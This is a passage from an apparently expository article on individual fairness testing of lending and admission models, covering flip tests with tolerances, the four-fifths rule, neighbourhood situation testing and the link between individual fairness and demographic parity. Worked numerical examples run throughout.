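To allow a gap, the condition needs an extra term. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, require that

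|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ d(p, q) + τ,

where f is the score and τ is a small constant, which they note that Dwork and colleagues fix at zero. For a flipped pair at distance zero, τ is the tolerance. (Their scores run from −1 to 1, so a τ of 0.10 corresponds to an ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.) One could instead set the distance between the two versions of a person at ε. The arithmetic would be the same, but the lender would then be claiming that a man and a woman with identical files differ slightly as borrowers, and it would have to defend that claim.

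A related definition, (ε, δ)-individual fairness, requires that two people at most ε apart get outputs at most δ apart. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, explain how it differs from the Lipschitz condition when distance depends on x alone. The Lipschitz condition limits the gap in outputs to some multiple of the distance, so two people with the same x, whose distance is zero, must get the same output. Under (ε, δ)-individual fairness, their outputs may differ by up to δ. The flip test with a tolerance is therefore a special case of this definition, with δ as the tolerance.

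*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) calls the flip test with a tolerance a special case of the Lipschitz condition. But it also measures distance on the non-protected attributes, which puts a flipped pair at distance zero, so the claim is true only for a tolerance of zero. In *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019), ε is instead the multiplier on the distance, so raising it makes no difference to a flipped pair.

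The distance can also cover the protected attribute, as it does in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022). If it puts a man and a woman with otherwise identical files more than ε apart, the (ε, δ) definition doesn't limit how differently they can be treated, even though they are the pair that the flip test compares.

Choosing a distance is the hardest part of applying the broader principle. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum warn that an apparently objective measure, such as the difference between two credit scores, may reflect past discrimination. The flip test avoids most of this work because it requires only the judgement that two people with the same x should count as alike, though people can dispute that judgement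 too.

A tester also has to decide whether to limit the difference between two scores or their ratio. Suppose each score is the chance of getting an interview. Rises from 2% to 7% and from 50% to 55% are both gaps of 0.05, but the first more than triples the chance, while the second raises it by a tenth. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative D based on ratios. For each outcome, it divides the larger of the two probabilities by the smaller, then takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. This gives about 1.25 for the first rise and 0.11 for the second. A limit on ratios suits decisions that favour few people, because a small absolute gap can then make up most of someone's chance.

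### Where a number can come from

These definitions do not set a value for ε. Rothblum and Yona say only that the gap they permit is a constant close to zero. Researchers who want a less arbitrary number often take one from discrimination law.

The usual candidate for the tolerance is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. As Maity, Xue and colleagues quote it in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (2021), an employer should select people from each racial, ethnic or sex group at no less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants should therefore hire at least 40% of female applicants, and one that hires 5% of men should hire at least 4% of women.

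The four-fifths rule limits a ratio between groups, and the result depends heavily on how a tester applies it to individuals. For each of the five loan applicants, the score as a woman is at least 83% of the score as a man, so all five pass if the four-fifths limit applies to scores. This includes B and E, who get the loan as men but not as women. The decisions fail the same limit, because four of the five applicants get the loan as men and two get it as women, a ratio of one half.

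Luong, Ruggieri and Turini attribute another number, a 5% difference, to UK law, and this would set t at 0.05. That figure is not safe to cite as a British legal standard, because the Equality Act 2010, the main discrimination statute in Great Britain, gives no percentage. The test in the Act is whether a practice puts a group at "a particular disadvantage".

Maity and colleagues make the most explicit attempt to turn a legal threshold into one for individuals. They use the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. They reason that if a group's selection rate may fall to four-fifths of the best rate, then a person's loss may rise to five-fourths, or 1.25 times, its original value when the person is replaced by a similar one. This is an analogy, since a selection rate is the share of people who get something rather than a measure of error.

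Their test starts from a person in the audit data and alters the record in small steps. Each step increases the model's loss, with a penalty for moving away from the original person by a distance that counts protected differences as zero. The auditor divides the final loss by the original one, averages this ratio over n people to get S, and calculates

T = S − 1.645 V/√n,

where V is the standard deviation of the ratios. The model fails if T exceeds 1.25. Subtracting the second term keeps the chance of wrongly failing an acceptable model to about 5% in large samples. The limit applies to the average ratio, however, so some people's losses can rise by far more than a quarter in a model that passes.

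Maity and colleagues tried this on models that predict income from the Adult Census data. None of the models received sex or race as an input, so they would all have passed a flip test on either attribute. To find similar people, the researchers fitted one model to predict sex and another to predict race from the remaining attributes. They counted any difference along those two models' directions as a difference in a protected attribute. The results below summarise ten repetitions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

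| Model | T | Times failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 81.7% |
| Sex and race directions removed from the data | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 82.5% |
| Trained for group fairness | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 80.0% |
| Trained for individual fairness | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 76.5% |

The results for the ordinary network and the network trained for individual fairness are so far apart that the choice of 1.25 as the limit hardly matters for them. It matters more for the model with the sex and race directions removed, which would probably have passed most of the time with a limit of 2.

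A simulation by the same researchers shows how much a limit of 1.25 can let through. They generated data with two attributes, one of which the model should ignore, and tested a range of logistic regressions. A fair model would give the irrelevant attribute a weight of zero, but the test passed models with weights of up to about 1.5. For two people one unit apart on that attribute, a weight of 1.5 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 4.5, enough to raise a score from 0.50 to 0.82. How large a difference one unit is depends on how the attribute is scaled, and Maity and colleagues say the seriousness of such violations depends on the problem. They reasonably suggest a smaller limit for auditors who want a stricter guarantee, so the four-fifths rule does not settle which limit to use.

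Measurement error is another possible basis for ε. If misstating an applicant's income by a few hundred pounds moves her score by 0.02, a lender might argue that a gap of 0.02 between the sexes is too small to matter. But income errors raise some scores and lower others, so they may largely cancel out over many applicants, while a gap that always favours men will not. A deterministic model also adds no noise of its own, because it returns the same two scores every time. Random variation is a better reason for a tolerance when a model can give different answers to the same input. The tester should then run the unchanged record several times before flipping the protected attribute, to learn how large a gap can arise by chance.

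The most defensible approach, I would say if the choice were a lender's, is to start from the consequences.

A lender that wants sex to decide at most 1% of its cases can lower ε until no more than 1% of applicants score within ε of the cut-off. Where the score sets a price, the lender can convert ε into money, which makes it much easier to debate whether the tolerance is acceptable. If each 0.01 of score changes the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, a tolerance of 0.05 permits a difference of 0.5 percentage points, or about £50 a year on a £10,000 loan.

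Whatever the basis for choosing epsilon, the tester should set it before seeing the results. A developer who had already seen the five applicants' gaps could choose 0.12 so that all five would pass.

### Testing against a tolerance instead of zero

A conventional statistical test checks whether the data are compatible with a gap of exactly zero. It will detect a gap of a tenth of a percentage point if there is enough data, and it can miss a gap of ten points if there is very little. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets in advance. Their methods concern gaps between groups, but the same reasoning applies to flip tests.

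To certify a violation, the auditor first assumes that the true gap is between zero and the tolerance, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very surprising for every gap in that range. In practice, the auditor needs to check only a gap equal to the tolerance, where a false alarm is most likely. The method also gives a lower limit for the true gap. If this limit is above the tolerance, the auditor certifies a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds the tolerance.

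Certification protects the model's owner from false accusations but misses many real violations. Tang and colleagues therefore add more sensitive methods for screening, where a missed violation may do more harm than an unnecessary warning. They simulated audits of 26 groups with 1,000 observations in all. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, so that any flag was a mistake, certification flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening method did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance of 0.25 by 0.20, certification caught 12% of the violations and the same screening method caught 46%. Tang and colleagues warn against treating a screening alert as a formal finding; it is a reason to collect more data.

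They also applied the methods to COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Among 2,174 Black and white defendants with scores of 5 or more, a larger share of the Black defendants reoffended. The lower limit for the difference was 2.51 percentage points at 90% confidence, which is a certified violation if the tolerance is one percentage point but not if it is three.

An audit that fails to certify a violation does not prove that the model is within the tolerance. The COMPAS result, for example, is compatible with a true difference of four points, and a small enough audit will rarely certify a violation. A lender that wants to demonstrate compliance has to presume that its model is over the limit and show that the data would be surprising if that were true. Tang and colleagues leave a sensitive screening method for this reversed test to future work.

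The reversed version can be simple for a flip test. If the model is deterministic, the tester knows each person's gap exactly, and the only uncertainty is whether the people tested resemble future applicants. If 12 of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants have a gap above ε, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all such applicants do.

### The case against any tolerance

Suppose a developer writes a rule that subtracts 0.04 from every woman's score. At a tolerance of 0.05, the model still passes the test for everybody. A woman who would otherwise have scored 0.53 now scores 0.49, and at a cut-off of 0.50 the lender refuses her because she is a woman. Any tolerance above zero allows a deliberate penalty of this kind if the penalty is small enough.

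Critics can argue that the size of the penalty does not matter. The American doctrine of disparate treatment, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe it in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, prohibits a decision-maker from using the protected attribute in the decision process. On that view, a bank discriminates if it charges Black customers even one pound more.

On one view, a tolerance only determines when an auditor starts asking questions. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, point out that discrimination tests can provide only prima facie evidence, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer from the decision-maker. A model that stays within the tolerance avoids an automatic inquiry, but this does not show that it treats women lawfully or fairly, even if the tolerance is zero. *What's fair about individual fairness* points to cases in which a decision-maker treats similar people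 similarly but makes them worse off for no good reason. For instance, a lender that refuses every applicant passes at any tolerance.

This reply is more convincing for tests on human decision-makers, where a small difference may be due to chance. When a model is deterministic, a gap of 0.04 between two versions of the same person comes from the protected attribute, and the auditor has little reason to ignore it just because it is below ε. The auditor can report the direction of each gap alongside the test result. The 0.04 deduction would then be obvious, because every woman would score exactly 0.04 lower than she would as a man.

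Xu and Strohmer allow a gap for a different reason. They want models to be able to use the protected attribute to bring groups' outcomes closer together, which may require different scores for people with the same x. Critics of any use of the attribute will object to this as well. But the formula |s(x, 0) − s(x, 1)| ≤ ε ignores the sign of the gap, so it permits a penalty against a disadvantaged group as well as a correction in its favour. Allowing only the correction requires a separate limit for each direction.

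## How is the test done with only records of past decisions?

A model can score the same applicant twice, once as a woman and once as a man, but a loan officer's past decision cannot be rerun. If the bank refused a woman, its records do not show what would have happened to a man with the same file. An investigator who has only the records must therefore compare her with similar people who actually applied.

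The neighbourhood test, which Luong, Ruggieri and Turini introduced in 2011, compares how the bank treated the women most like a given female applicant with how it treated the men most like her. It needs a table with one row per applicant, giving the protected attribute, the decision and the other attributes. Ruggieri and Turini's *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* notes that application forms usually record sex and age but may leave out race and religion, which the investigator has to collect, for instance by surveying the applicants.

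### From neighbours to a verdict

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the attributes that the decision-maker may legally take into account, such as income and repayment history. Only these count towards similarity.
2. Define a distance between any two people on those attributes.
3. For each woman the bank refused, find the k women and the k men nearest to her.
4. Subtract the refusal rate among those men from the refusal rate among those women.

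The original distance is a plain sum over the n chosen attributes,

d(r, s) = vd₁(r₁, s₁) + vd₂(r₂, s₂) + … + vdₙ(rₙ, sₙ),

where vdᵢ measures how far two people, r and s, differ on attribute i. For a category such as housing, a common choice is 0 if the two match and 1 if they do not. For a number, it is the gap between the two values divided by the range in the data. Suppose a man and a woman have the same job, one rents and the other owns, and their savings differ by £2,000 in records where savings run from zero to £20,000. The distance between them is 0 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the difference in housing counts ten times as much as the difference in savings.

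Let p₁ be the refusal rate among the k nearest women and p₂ the rate among the k nearest men. A refused woman is t-discriminated if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ t,

where t is the neighbourhood threshold. To describe a whole set of records, Žliobaitė gives the share of refused people in the protected group whose difference reaches t.

With a small k, a difference can easily arise by chance. The method therefore has a stricter version that subtracts the half-width of a confidence interval before comparing the result with t. At 95% confidence, the half-width is

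h = 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)/k ),

and the test flags the woman only if p₁ − p₂ − h ≥ t.

If k = 16 and the bank refused 10 of the 16 nearest women and 4 of the 16 nearest men, the refusal rates are 0.625 and 0.25, a difference of 0.375. Subtracting the half-width of about 0.318 leaves a corrected difference of about 0.057. The test flags this woman at t = 0.05 but not at t = 0.10. Without the correction, it would flag her at either threshold.

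If the bank had refused one more of the 16 men, the corrected difference would be −0.016, and the test would not flag her even at t = 0. A single flag is therefore weak evidence. False alarms also accumulate when an investigator tests everybody. At t = 0, the corrected test would wrongly flag roughly 2.5% of refused women at a bank that ignored sex. A higher t reduces that percentage.

### The German credit experiment

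Luong, Ruggieri and Turini tried the method on the German Credit data, with non-single women as the protected group and a bad credit rating standing for a refusal. A list of flagged women does not tell a regulator which practice to investigate. The researchers therefore marked each woman as discriminated against or not, and trained a decision tree to predict that mark from her other attributes. Each path through such a tree is a rule that describes a kind of applicant, perhaps women who want a loan for a new car and have little in savings. (They also changed the flagged decisions and trained new models on the altered records.)

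Ruggieri and Turini later built this step into a longer procedure, drawn from a case study of gender in the funding of research proposals. They prefer a small tree to a more accurate large one because a lawyer must be able to read it. They rank the rules by the share of people each rule covers who are flagged, the share of all flagged people it covers, and the average difference in refusal rates. They then run a statistical check with logistic regression before an expert examines the few top-ranked rules.

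We can learn very little about any bank from the experiment. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data, lists severe errors in the original coding. Non-single women share a code with single men, so that code doesn't identify an applicant's sex. The experiment's group of non-single women must therefore have included single men. The same error affects every flip test of sex on this dataset.

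The more serious problem is that all 1,000 people in the data had already received their loans. The "good" or "bad" label records whether they kept to the contract, so the "refused" women were borrowers who failed to repay as agreed. A gap between the sexes in that label is a gap in repayment, and it can't show that a loan officer treated anyone differently. The experiment demonstrates how the method works, but its results are not evidence of discrimination.

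### How many neighbours

The choice of k can change the result of a case even when the refusal rates stay the same, as they do in the table, at 62.5% for women and 25% for men.

| k | Women refused | Men refused | Difference | Half-width | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.450 | −0.075 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.318 | 0.057 |
| 32 | 20 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
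| 64 | 40 | 16 | 0.375 | 0.159 | 0.216 |

At t = 0.10, the test does not flag the bank's decision when k, the number of neighbours on each side, is 8 or 16, but it does when k is 32 or 64. With a large k, however, some neighbours may be poor comparisons, since the 64th nearest man may have little in common with the woman who complained. Ruggieri and Turini recommend repeating the calculation for several values of k and studying the distribution of the differences.

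The formula fails when k is very small. If k is 4 and the bank refused all four women and none of the four men, both terms under the square root are zero. The half-width is then also zero, which implies no uncertainty in a result based on only eight people.

### Which attributes count

The original method lets the investigator choose the attributes and weights them equally. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy set of loan records. A Black applicant who had defaulted before was refused a loan. One white applicant asked for the same amount but had never defaulted, and another had defaulted but asked for less. Adding up the differences with equal weight puts both at the same distance from the Black applicant, although a past default surely matters more to a lender than the size of the request. Postcode is even harder to handle because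 it may reflect someone's means, which a lender can reasonably consider, or it may be a proxy for race.

*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses a causal network to choose the attributes for its distance measure. A causal network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. The distance measure uses only the attributes with an arrow directly to the decision, except the protected attribute.

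The choice of attributes used to compare applicants can change the result, as an invented example in *Anti-discrimination learning* (Zhang and Wu, 2017) shows. A university rejected a woman who applied to study computer science with a B in her test. Its records also show that she is short and light. It admitted a man who applied for the same subject with a B, but he is tall and heavy. It rejected another man with a B who matches her in height and weight but applied for a different subject. If every attribute counts, the second man is her nearest male neighbour, and there is no sign of discrimination. If only subject and score count, the first man matches her exactly, and his admission suggests discrimination.

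The method also uses the network to weight each attribute. It estimates how much the chance of admission would change if that attribute moved from one person's value to the other's while the rest stayed fixed. It multiplies this effect by the ordinary difference between the two values and adds up the products for all the attributes. In the example, the university admitted half of the computer science applicants with an A, half of those with a B and none of those with a C. A and B are therefore closer together than B and C, though each pair is one grade apart.

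All this depends on having the right network. Lenders objects that experts can't always provide one and that programs that infer one from data are not very reliable. A single missing arrow removes an attribute from the distance.

### Learning the distance from the decisions

Lenders and Toon Calders proposed an alternative in 2021 that needs no network. Their distance is

d(x, y) = √( w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)² ),

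and a program learns the weights w from the records. It looks for weights that bring people with the same outcome close together and push people with different outcomes apart. A penalty on large weights drives the weight of an irrelevant attribute towards zero.

While it learns, the program compares women only with women and men only with men. Suppose a biased employer pays men more. Men are also taller on average, so height would seem to predict pay in the pooled data, even though it predicts nothing among men alone or women alone. Lenders proves that an attribute gets a weight of exactly zero in the ideal solution if it adds no information about the outcome once the protected attribute is known.

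That proof does not cover a bank that actually refuses people by postcode. Such a bank approves, within each racial group, applicants from some postcodes and refuses those from others, so postcode predicts the outcome and is given a weight. A causal network would likewise have an arrow from postcode to decision. Both refinements take the decision-maker's criteria largely as given, and compare a refused Black applicant with white applicants from similar postcodes. Zhang and Wu state that their method deals only with direct discrimination. An investigator who thinks a criterion is unfair has to remove it by hand.

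Lenders tried the three distances on the Adult Census data, where the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000. One person in the data was 44, had a doctorate and a government job, and worked 38 hours a week. These are that person's ten nearest neighbours under each distance:

| Distance | With a doctorate | In government jobs | Average weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 42.6 |
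| Causal network | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 55.9 |
| Learned weights | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 41.6 |

The causal network had no arrow from working hours to income, so it selected neighbours who worked almost 18 hours a week more and would make poor comparators in a dispute about pay. The plain sum matched the type of employer perfectly but missed four doctorates. The learned distance looks best here, but the data do not record who suffered discrimination, so nobody can check which distance identifies the right people. On simulated records, where the researchers had added the discrimination, the learned distance did better than the other two, especially when the data contained several irrelevant attributes.

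Lenders and Calders also changed the test by dropping the female neighbours and scoring a refused woman by the approval rate among her k nearest men. In the example with k = 16, the bank approved 12 of the men, so her score would be 0.75. This is closer to the original idea of comparing one woman with similar men, but it has a flaw, which Lenders acknowledges. If an employer hires 80% of equally able men and 80% of equally able women, every rejected woman scores about 0.80 despite the equal hiring rates.

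They address this by raising the threshold, t. They assume that men with an unfavourable outcome did not suffer discrimination, calculate the same score for them, and set t at the top of the normal range of those scores. For k, they try 10, 20, 30 and 40 and use the value that gives the best predictions of men's outcomes from those of similar men. Both choices rely on the men's outcomes being fair.

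### Distant neighbours and favouritism

Every version so far takes the k nearest people, however far away they are. This does little harm when there are few attributes, but each added attribute makes it harder to find similar people. If 10,000 applicants are described by three attributes with five values each, there are 125 possible combinations, with an average of 80 people in each. With eight such attributes, there are 390,625 combinations, and most of them are empty.

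*From Laws to Algorithms*, by Iritie and Lenders, gives an example from the COMPAS data on defendants. One Black defendant was 45 and had 38 prior offences. The nearest white defendant was 56 and had 17. A test that always takes the nearest neighbour would require the same score for both.

The test can use a maximum distance, m, set at the upper end of the normal range of distances between people and their nearest neighbours. Everyone within m of a person counts as a neighbour, however many there are. A person with nobody from the other group within m gets no result.

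The researchers also measure favouritism. In the loan example, a refused woman's discrimination score is the approval rate among men within m minus the approval rate among women within m. An approved man's favouritism score is the refusal rate among women within m minus the refusal rate among men within m. Either score can be negative, which would point to bias in the other direction. They test whether the difference is statistically significant instead of comparing it with a threshold.

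The COMPAS analysis covered scores for Black defendants with a medium or high risk rating and white defendants with a low one. About 12% had a statistically significant score, and 27% had a difference that could be due to chance. The rest could not be tested, because 17% had no near neighbours and 44% had too few for the significance test.

Most of the significant discrimination scores were around 0.17, and most favouritism scores were around 0.35. Both could have reflected the same unequal treatment, since a harshly rated Black defendant may closely resemble a leniently rated white one in the data. To check, Iritie and Lenders changed the outcomes of the Black defendants with positive scores and ran the test again. Favouritism remained, so a test limited to refused members of the disadvantaged group would have missed it.

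The 2021 method could not flag anybody in these data. White defendants with unfavourable ratings often had white neighbours with favourable ones, which raised the threshold t to about 1.12, but a score is a proportion and cannot exceed 1. The newer method flagged 221 Black defendants.

The usual significance test requires at least five refusals and five approvals in each set of neighbours. When that condition fails, Iritie and Lenders use a simpler test that treats the difference between two rates as if it were a single rate. This can make a case with too little data for the usual test look stronger. The loan example has only 4 refusals among the 16 men, so the simpler test would apply. It puts the lower limit of the difference at about 0.18, three times the 0.057 from the ordinary formula.

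A maximum distance can also prevent the test from detecting differences in treatment when groups live apart. Žliobaitė imagines a city where all white residents live in one neighbourhood and all non-white residents in another, and a bank lends only in the first. If location is the only attribute, each person's nearest neighbours all got the same decision, so "consistency", a measure that compares people with neighbours from any group, would show no problem. The neighbourhood test compares non-white residents with white residents across town, which gives the largest possible difference. A strict maximum distance would exclude those comparators, and the test would give no result.

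### The "fliptest" in Amazon SageMaker

Investigators can apply the neighbourhood test to a model's predictions as well as to human decisions. Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building models, includes a version that AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* defines as

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻)/n.

Here n is the number of people in the disfavoured group, say women. F⁺ is the number of women who got an unfavourable prediction while their nearest male neighbours got a favourable one, and F⁻ is the number of women for whom the reverse is true. The result lies between −1 and 1.

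Despite its name, the metric compares different people rather than flipping anyone's protected attribute, so the difference between their predictions may come from the rest of their files. A model that never receives sex as an input passes the flip test automatically, but its FT can still be well above zero, because the nearest men differ from the women in other ways that may affect the predictions. A high FT could therefore mean that the model uses a proxy for sex, or only that the matches are poor.

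The subtraction also hides differences that cancel out. If 150 of 1,000 women do worse than their male neighbours and another 150 do better, FT is zero, just as it is when no woman gets a different prediction from her neighbours. AWS accurately describes values near zero as a balance between the two kinds of difference, but zero does not mean "no discrimination". Reporting F⁺ and F⁻ separately distinguishes the two cases.

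### What the records leave out

A larger dataset provides closer neighbours, but it does not help if the records omit something the decision-maker considered. Zhang and Wu illustrate this with an invented university that admits men and women at the same rate within each subject and score band.

| Test score | Subject | Women applying | Men applying | Admission rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
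| Low | Computer science | 450 | 150 | 20% |
| Low | Electrical engineering | 150 | 450 | 40% |
| High | Computer science | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| High | Electrical engineering | 100 | 300 | 70% |

If the records omit the subject each person applied for, the investigator can match applicants only by score. Among low scorers, the university admitted 25% of the women and 35% of the men, and among high scorers, 55% and 65%. The refusal rates differ by 0.10 in both bands, although the university treated nobody differently because of sex. The gap arises because women applied more often for the subject that was harder to get into. Since the gap is not due to chance, a confidence interval does not guard against this error, and more applicants would only make the investigator more confident in wrongly concluding that the university discriminated.

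An omission can also hide discrimination. Suppose the low scorers' preferences were reversed, so that 450 of the 600 women and 150 of the 600 men chose electrical engineering. Suppose also that the university admitted men at the same rates as before, but women at only 10% in computer science and 30% in electrical engineering. It would then admit 25% of each sex overall. An investigator who could not see which subject each person applied for would find no difference, even though every woman in the band had a chance ten percentage points lower than a man who applied for the same subject.

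This problem especially affects human decisions. A loan officer may have met the applicant, and a recruiter may have read a reference that never reached the database. Decision-makers can nearly always cite unrecorded information like this, and investigators can seldom test the explanation without more evidence. Adding every available attribute to the comparison is also risky, because some may be proxies for the protected attribute or may themselves result from earlier discrimination. A variant called counterfactual situation testing adjusts such attributes before searching for comparators.

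*Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) uses propensity scores, a statistical tool from studies of cause and effect. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with a given set of attributes belongs to the protected group. Investigators can match men and women on this one number instead of a dozen, which eases the shortage of neighbours. The score still depends on the attributes in the records, so it cannot correct for the missing subject in the university example. Zhang and Wu add that including the wrong attributes in the score can even increase the error, and that an investigator cannot tell from the data alone which ones are wrong.

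## How does it differ from demographic parity, and can a model satisfy both?

The flip test and the neighbourhood test both start from one person and look for a comparator. Demographic parity starts from totals. It requires a lender to approve the same share of men as of women, whoever the individual men and women are:

Pr(yes | man) = Pr(yes | woman).

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school whose applicants are half male and half female. The school satisfies demographic parity if the students it admits are also half male and half female.

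Two approval rates are rarely identical, so auditors usually allow a gap here as well. If β is the largest gap they accept, the requirement becomes

|Pr(yes | man) − Pr(yes | woman)| ≤ β.

Dwork and colleagues write this limit as ε, but here it is β, and ε is the tolerance for situation testing. A β of 0.05 lets a lender approve 50% of men and 45% of women, but it doesn't limit how much any one woman's score would change if her record listed her as a man. An ε of 0.05 limits that change for each person but doesn't directly limit the approval rates. Some auditors limit the ratio of the approval rates rather than the difference between them, as the four-fifths rule does.

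Xu and Strohmer use a stricter version of demographic parity, in which the distribution of scores must be the same in every group, so parity holds at any cut-off. A lender that has matched its approval rates only at a cut-off of 0.50 may lose parity if it moves the cut-off to 0.60.

The tests also need different information. An auditor can check parity without running the model, but has to know which group each person belongs to. A flip test requires access to the model but not the applicants' true sex, because the tester enters both values anyway. A lender using the same model can also meet parity one year and miss it the next if a different mix of people applies for loans, whereas the result of the strict global flip test doesn't depend on who applies.

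### Three models for the same applicants

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women earn more than the lender's income threshold. Another 20 men and 30 women earn less than that but more than a second, lower threshold, and the remaining 20 men and 40 women fall below both. Half of each group lives north of the river that runs through the city.

The lender could apply the higher bar to everyone. It could apply the higher bar to men and the lower one to women, so that 60 of each qualify. Or it could ignore income and approve men who live north of the river and women who live south of it.

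| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap | Decisions that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 60 | 30 | 30 points | none | 0% |
| Two bars | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 women, 20 men | 25% |
| River | 50 | 50 | 0 | all 200 | 100% |

With two bars, decisions flip only for people who earn between them. The 30 women would lose their loans if their records listed them as men, and the 20 men would gain loans if theirs listed them as women. The river model is an absurd lending policy, but it has perfect parity and the worst possible flip rate. Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a program that lends to every green applicant and no purple applicants in Europe, and does the reverse in Asia.

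The two measures can disagree this much because a parity gap has two sources. One is the effect of the sex entry, which is the difference between how many of the 100 men the model approves and how many it would approve if their records listed them as women. The rest of the gap comes from other differences between the men's files and the women's.

| Model | Men approved | Same men, recorded as women | Women approved | Effect of the sex entry | Effect of other attributes |
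|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| Two bars | 60 | 80 | 60 | −20 | +20 |
| River | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to the parity gap. With a single bar, the whole gap comes from income. With two bars, the sex entry works against men by 20 points and cancels the 20 points that they gain from income. With the river model, the sex entry has no net effect because 50 men would lose their loans and another 50 would gain them. A flip test ignores the last column, and it counts every change caused by the sex entry, including those that cancel out in the total. (Lawyers draw a roughly similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.)

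If men and women had the same mix of incomes and other attributes, the last column would always be zero. The parity gap would then be the net effect of the flips, so it could never exceed the flip rate.

Can any model satisfy both requirements for these applicants? Approving everyone does, and so does refusing everyone or giving everyone the same chance in a lottery. If the lender looks only at which of the three income bands someone is in, there is little else it can do. Let h, m and l be the chances of a loan in the high, middle and low bands. The chances do not depend on sex, so the model passes the strict flip test. Parity requires

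0.60h + 0.20m + 0.20l = 0.30h + 0.30m + 0.40l,

which simplifies to h = (m + 2l)/3. The chance in the high band must therefore be an average of the chances in the two lower bands. Unless the lender gives some poorer applicants a better chance than richer ones, all three chances have to be equal.

The lender can pass both tests more easily if it finds a useful criterion that men and women meet equally often. If 45 people in each group have never missed a bill, a model that approves exactly those people has a flip rate of zero and no parity gap. Whether a useful model can pass both tests therefore depends heavily on the applicants and on what the lender knows about them.

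### Small gaps that add up

A model can pass a situation test with a tolerance on scores and still approve two groups at very different rates. Suppose that men and women have the same mix of other attributes, and that a model takes 0.03 off every woman's score. Flipping the sex entry moves each score by 0.03, so everyone passes at ε = 0.05. But if the lender's cut-off is 0.50, it refuses every woman who would have scored at least 0.50 and less than 0.53 without the deduction. If that is 20 women in every 100, and the lender approves 60 men in every 100, it approves only 40 women in every 100, a gap of 20 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, well below four-fifths.

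The flip rate is also 20%, or 40 of the 200 applicants. The 20 women would get loans if they were men, and the 20 men in the same score range would lose theirs if they were women.

The cut-off turns a gap of 0.03 in scores into a gap of 20 points in approval rates. If the lender treated scores as chances in a lottery, as Dwork and colleagues do, each woman's chance of a loan would be 0.03 lower and the expected approval rates would differ by three points. With a cut-off and matching groups, the difference can be as large as the share of applicants who score within ε of the cut-off. It reaches that size only if the gaps all favour the same group. If the model favours men in half of the close cases and women in the other half, the approval rates may not differ at all. An auditor who allows a tolerance on scores should therefore calculate the approval rates too.

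### When individual fairness guarantees parity

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a parity gap their criterion permits. Under their Lipschitz condition, two people's chances of a positive decision may differ by no more than the distance between them, so the largest possible parity gap depends on how far apart the two groups are.

To measure that, picture each group as a pile of earth spread over all possible files, with more earth where there are more applicants. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Dwork and colleagues proved that a model that meets the Lipschitz condition never has a parity gap larger than this distance, and that some such model reaches the limit if no two people are more than 1 apart.

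The upper limit follows from the plan for moving the earth, which pairs the women with the men, in fractions if necessary. Within each pair, the chances of a loan differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so the average difference over all pairs is no larger than the average distance, which is the work done.

In the income example, suppose neighbouring bands are 0.2 apart, so the high and low bands are 0.4 apart. To turn the women's distribution into the men's, 10% of the women have to move from the middle band to the high one and 20% from the low band to the high one. The work is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.10, so the parity gap can't exceed ten points. A lender that gives the high, middle and low bands approval chances of 70%, 50% and 30% reaches this limit, approving 58% of men and 48% of women.

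The single-bar model has a gap of 30 points because it breaks this condition. It gives applicants in the high band a chance of 1 and applicants in the middle band a chance of 0, though the two bands are only 0.2 apart. It still passes the strict flip test, which compares people only when their files match. In effect, the flip test puts any two people with different files at a distance of 1. The earthmover distance between the men and women is then 0.30, so the flip test alone does little to limit the parity gap. Adding a tolerance that lets any two people's chances differ by an extra ε raises the limit on the parity gap by ε.

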